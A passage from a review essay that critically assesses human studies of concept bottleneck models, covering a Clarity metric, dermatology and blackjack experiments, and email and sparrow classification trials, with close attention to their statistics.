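Panousis and Marcos wanted a measure that comes closer to human judgement than sparsity or accuracy alone. Clarity is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

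Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A).

Clarity is the harmonic mean of S, the share of concepts that the model marks as absent; P, the precision of those it marks as present; and A, task accuracy. It stays low if any of the three is low. The top-rated bird model has S = 0.97, P = 0.54 and A = 0.77, which gives a Clarity of 0.72. Another model identifies species more accurately (A = 0.83), but only 15 percent of the concepts it marks as present are correct, so its Clarity is about a third.

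To validate the measure, they recruited 50 people online. Each judged 30 explanations from a pool of 800, which covered 100 bird photographs and eight models. Participants saw the active concepts, coloured by whether they counted for or against the model's answer, and rated from −2 to 2 how likely the answer was to be right. Panousis and Marcos call the average rating trust. It was 0.79 for models that had learned their concepts from human labels and −0.03 for models that took them from CLIP. Across the eight models, trust had the following correlations:

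| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Precision | 0.94 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 (not significant) |
| Task accuracy | −0.47 (not significant) |

Panousis and Marcos conclude that Clarity matches human trust much better than the standard measures do. With only eight models, however, the data can hardly distinguish Clarity from precision. The 95 percent confidence interval for precision's correlation runs from about 0.70 to 0.99, which includes Clarity's 0.97. The models also fall into two groups, one with good concepts and high ratings and one with poor concepts and low ratings. Two well-separated groups produce a high correlation almost regardless of the order within each.

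The larger problem is that the ratings record how right people thought a model was, and Panousis and Marcos averaged them without comparing each one with the model's actual answer. If participants had been good at telling right answers from wrong ones, the more accurate models should have received higher ratings, but the correlation with accuracy was, if anything, negative. People seem to have trusted models whose concepts looked sensible, which is reasonable but different from spotting errors.

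### Corrections made by real users

Koh and colleagues took their corrections from stored labels, but Furby and colleagues let people make them. Furby and colleagues describe their human studies as the first in which people worked jointly with concept bottlenecks.

In one study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth. They saw the model's diagnosis and its estimates of 22 clinical concepts, which they could change with sliders from 0 to 1. One group also saw saliency maps. Seven doctors made 93 changes in total, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. The concept values mostly became more accurate or stayed equally accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve.

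Furby and colleagues suspect that the model and the doctors relied on different concepts. They may be right, but the model's accuracy also dropped partly because doctors were experimenting with the sliders rather than correcting them. In 45 of the 93 changes, a doctor moved the same slider more than once or left it at an intermediate value, as someone might drag "plaque" up and down to see what happens.

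The doctors' own diagnoses were right 78.6 percent of the time among those who used the sliders and 78.0 percent among those who did not. Accuracy was higher with saliency maps (81.7 percent, against 75.0 percent without them), but with 12 people the difference could easily be due to chance. Every doctor had the model's diagnosis and editable concepts, so the study cannot show whether either one helped.

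#### Playing blackjack with a model

The other study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played 15 games of blackjack. A bottleneck model estimated concepts such as the total of the player's hand from images of the cards, then suggested a move. One version chose the best move for 98.9 percent of its test images, and a deliberately weakened version did so for 81.3 percent. Each version was tested with four kinds of support, which made eight groups of about 13 people. The table shows the percentage of moves that were the best available for each group except those with saliency maps.

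| Support | Accurate model | Weakened model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Move and fixed concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Move and editable concepts, players who edited | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| Move and editable concepts, players who did not | 86.6 | 75.7 |

Fixed concepts improved play compared with the suggested move alone (p = .042, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the concepts had no effect). The test was one-tailed, so it counted only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about .08. Editing had no statistically significant effect. Among players who could edit the concepts, those who did so played better than those who did not when the model was weakened, but slightly worse when it was accurate. With the accurate model, both groups did worse than players who could only look at the concepts.

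Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust, and conclude that editing can lead to over-trust because it raised agreement more than accuracy. But users of the accurate blackjack model agreed with it only about 80 percent of the time, although it was almost always right, so most of them would have played better by trusting it more.

Agreement is also ambiguous in the dermatology study. On images where the doctors moved no slider, they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time, while the model was right on 70 percent of all images. Furby and colleagues interpret this as over-trust among doctors who did not edit. But a doctor and a model judging independently can agree that often if they find the same images easy and make the same mistakes on the hard ones. Doctors are also more likely to move a slider when they already doubt the diagnosis, which would lower agreement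 on the edited images even if the sliders had no effect.

Blackjack players played one game without the model, in which they chose the best move 74.4 percent of the time. This game always came first, so practice may explain part of their later improvement.

Editing has worked better in a document recommender inspired by concept bottlenecks. Furby and colleagues report that its recommendations became 20 to 47 percent more accurate when users edited the concept values. The users may simply have supplied information about their own interests that the system lacked. In another study that Furby and colleagues cite, people who could direct an image classifier's attention to parts of a picture were no more accurate than people who saw fixed predictions (72.7 against 73.6 percent).

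### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole et al., 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 705 participants, and includes the control groups that Furby and colleagues lacked. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 classified bird photographs as showing Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each person classified ten items and received no feedback.

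The researchers assigned participants to one of four kinds of support:

- no support
- the model's predicted label
- the label and six concepts, shown as blue boxes if the model had detected them and grey boxes if not
- the same display, with boxes that the person could click to switch a concept on or off and see whether the label changed.

The researchers used only six concepts because of Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding about long lists. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". CUB labels describe whole species, so they chose photographs in which all six features were visible. For every participant, the model was right about eight of the ten items and wrong about two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

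| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

For emails, all three kinds of support beat no support and did not differ significantly from one another. For sparrows, both groups with concepts beat the unaided group (p = .016 and .005), while the label alone did not (p = .512). This does not show that concepts beat the label, because a direct comparison of editable concepts with the label alone found no significant difference (p = .637). The odds of a correct answer were 1.39 times as high with editable concepts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 2.1 before correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment is therefore consistent with both no benefit and a substantial one.

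Editing the concepts also had no measurable benefit over only seeing them. The two groups with concepts scored within a point of each other in both studies. Someone who copied the model every time would have scored 80 percent, and the best of the four groups scored only three points higher.

The unaided sparrow group also lost well over half of its participants before the analysis. Across the sparrow study, 196 people were dropped for failing an attention check, and 130 of them had no support. Bogani and colleagues think these participants may have overlooked instructions embedded in the text because their screens normally had so little of it. If the remaining 85 were unusually careful, their 73 percent is too high and the study understates what support adds.

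#### What the boxes concealed

Participants could not reliably predict the model's answer from the display, because they saw only blue or grey boxes, while the downstream model used the score behind each box, which ranged from −1 to 1. Suppose the model subtracts the score for "warm-coloured chest" from the score for "striped chest" and answers "Savannah" if the result is positive. A striped score of 0.9 and a warm-coloured score of 0.3 give "Savannah", and swapping the scores gives "Le Conte's", but participants see two blue boxes in both cases. The instructions warned them that the same boxes could lead to different answers. The study therefore tested whether concepts help people decide when they cannot fully simulate the model's output.

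Some boxes also had doubtful names. The bird encoder had learned one concept from labels for a brown crown and another from labels for the colour of the nape, the back of the neck. The researchers displayed these as "crested head" and "warm-coloured eyebrow" to make them easier to understand, so a participant who checked for a crest was checking for something the encoder had not learned to detect. In the email study, the encoder found only 7 percent of the messages that asked the reader to open an attachment and 24 percent of those that asked for a reply, although the model's overall test accuracy was 92 percent.

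#### Catching the model's mistakes

A group's accuracy is 0.8a + 0.2b, where a is its accuracy on the items the model got right and b is its accuracy on the others. Bogani and colleagues report most of these values for the sparrows. Those marked "about" are calculated from the formula, and rounding may put them off by up to five points.

| Support | Model right | Model wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
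| None | 74 | about 69 | 73 |
| Label only | 85 | about 55 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 90 | about 50 | 82 |
| Label and editable concepts | 89 | 60 | 83 |
| The same, only people who edited | 91 | 65 | 86 |

Seeing concepts made people more willing to accept the model's correct answers. When the model was wrong, every group that had its help did worse than people working without it, although none of these differences was statistically significant. The results give no sign that seeing fixed concepts helped anyone catch an error.

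The results for emails were more encouraging. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the label (p = .047). But they did no better than people without any support, so the concepts seem to have offset the harm of seeing a wrong label. People with editable concepts saw the same boxes but did not do significantly better than those who saw only the label, which makes the finding look fragile.

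#### The people who never clicked

About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 for the emails and 30 of 86 for the sparrows). When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the remaining sparrow group scored 86 percent, against 79 percent for the label alone (p = .049). This is the only comparison in either study in which editable concepts significantly beat the label overall.

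Excluding the 30 people who never edited undoes the random assignment, because the label-only group must also have contained people who would never have clicked on a box, and nobody could identify and exclude them. The 30 excluded people scored about 77 percent, calculated from the averages. Editing may have helped the others, or the people who edited may have been more careful to begin with.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement for the emails. Their supplementary tables weaken that reply. After the exclusion, the odds of a correct answer relative to the label-only group rose from 1.39 to 1.89 times for sparrows and from 1.15 to 1.41 times for emails. Answers about the emails were no better when people edited a concept (82 percent) than when they did not (83 percent). One would expect a gain without any benefit from the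 edits themselves if the editors were simply more engaged.

Comparing items gives a better argument for editing. With the sparrows, people were right 88 percent of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79 percent when they had not. The difference remained in an analysis that included only people who edited at least once and accounted for differences between participants and between pictures, so differences between people who chose to edit and people who didn't cannot easily explain it. But people still chose which pictures to edit, and may have chosen the ones in which they could see the features best.

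Most of the improvement after the exclusion came from items the model got right. Accuracy on these, eight items in ten, rose from 89 to 91 percent, which adds 1.6 points to the total. Accuracy on the two in ten it got wrong rose from 60 to 65 percent, which adds about one point, although Bogani and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to people resisting the model's mistakes. The advantage over the label alone also came mostly from correct predictions and was statistically significant only for those. Editing seems to have helped people mainly by reassuring them when the model was right.

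People tended to edit the right concepts. They changed 33 percent of the wrongly detected bird features and 5 percent of the correctly detected ones. For the emails, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. Still, two thirds of the wrong bird features stayed wrong, and even the people who made edits fixed only about half, whereas an intervention curve assumes that people fix all of them.

#### Confidence and trust

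People who could edit concepts were more confident about the sparrows than people with no support, but not about the emails. The three supported groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire with eight statements about trust. When people who never edited were excluded, those who had edited concepts agreed less with one statement in both studies, "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user", than those who had seen only the label. It's hard to call this better judgement, because the model was right 80 percent of the time and unaided participants were right 73 to 76 percent of the time.

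Visible mistakes in the concepts may be one reason for lower trust. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrows, each additional wrong concept lowered the odds of following a correct prediction by an estimated 28% among people who could not edit the concepts. Among people who could edit them, the estimate was a slight increase. The two estimates differed significantly from each other (p = .042), but neither differed significantly from no effect.

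#### Why the two tasks differed

Bogani and colleagues recommend concept bottlenecks for tasks that people find difficult, with easily identified concepts and users willing to interact with the model. This is plausible, but the effects of these conditions cannot be separated using the two studies. The sparrows were less familiar than the emails, and their concepts were also clearer. Two of the researchers, labelling independently, agreed on 90 percent of the bird concepts and 74 percent of the email concepts. Either difference could explain why concepts seemed more useful for the birds. An experiment with familiar objects and clear concepts, or with unfamiliar objects and vague ones, would help distinguish the two explanations.

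Both tasks also had only two possible answers. With more classes, people may be less sure of themselves and have more to gain from a model's help. But as Bogani and colleagues point out, the model would usually need more concepts, which would give people more to read.
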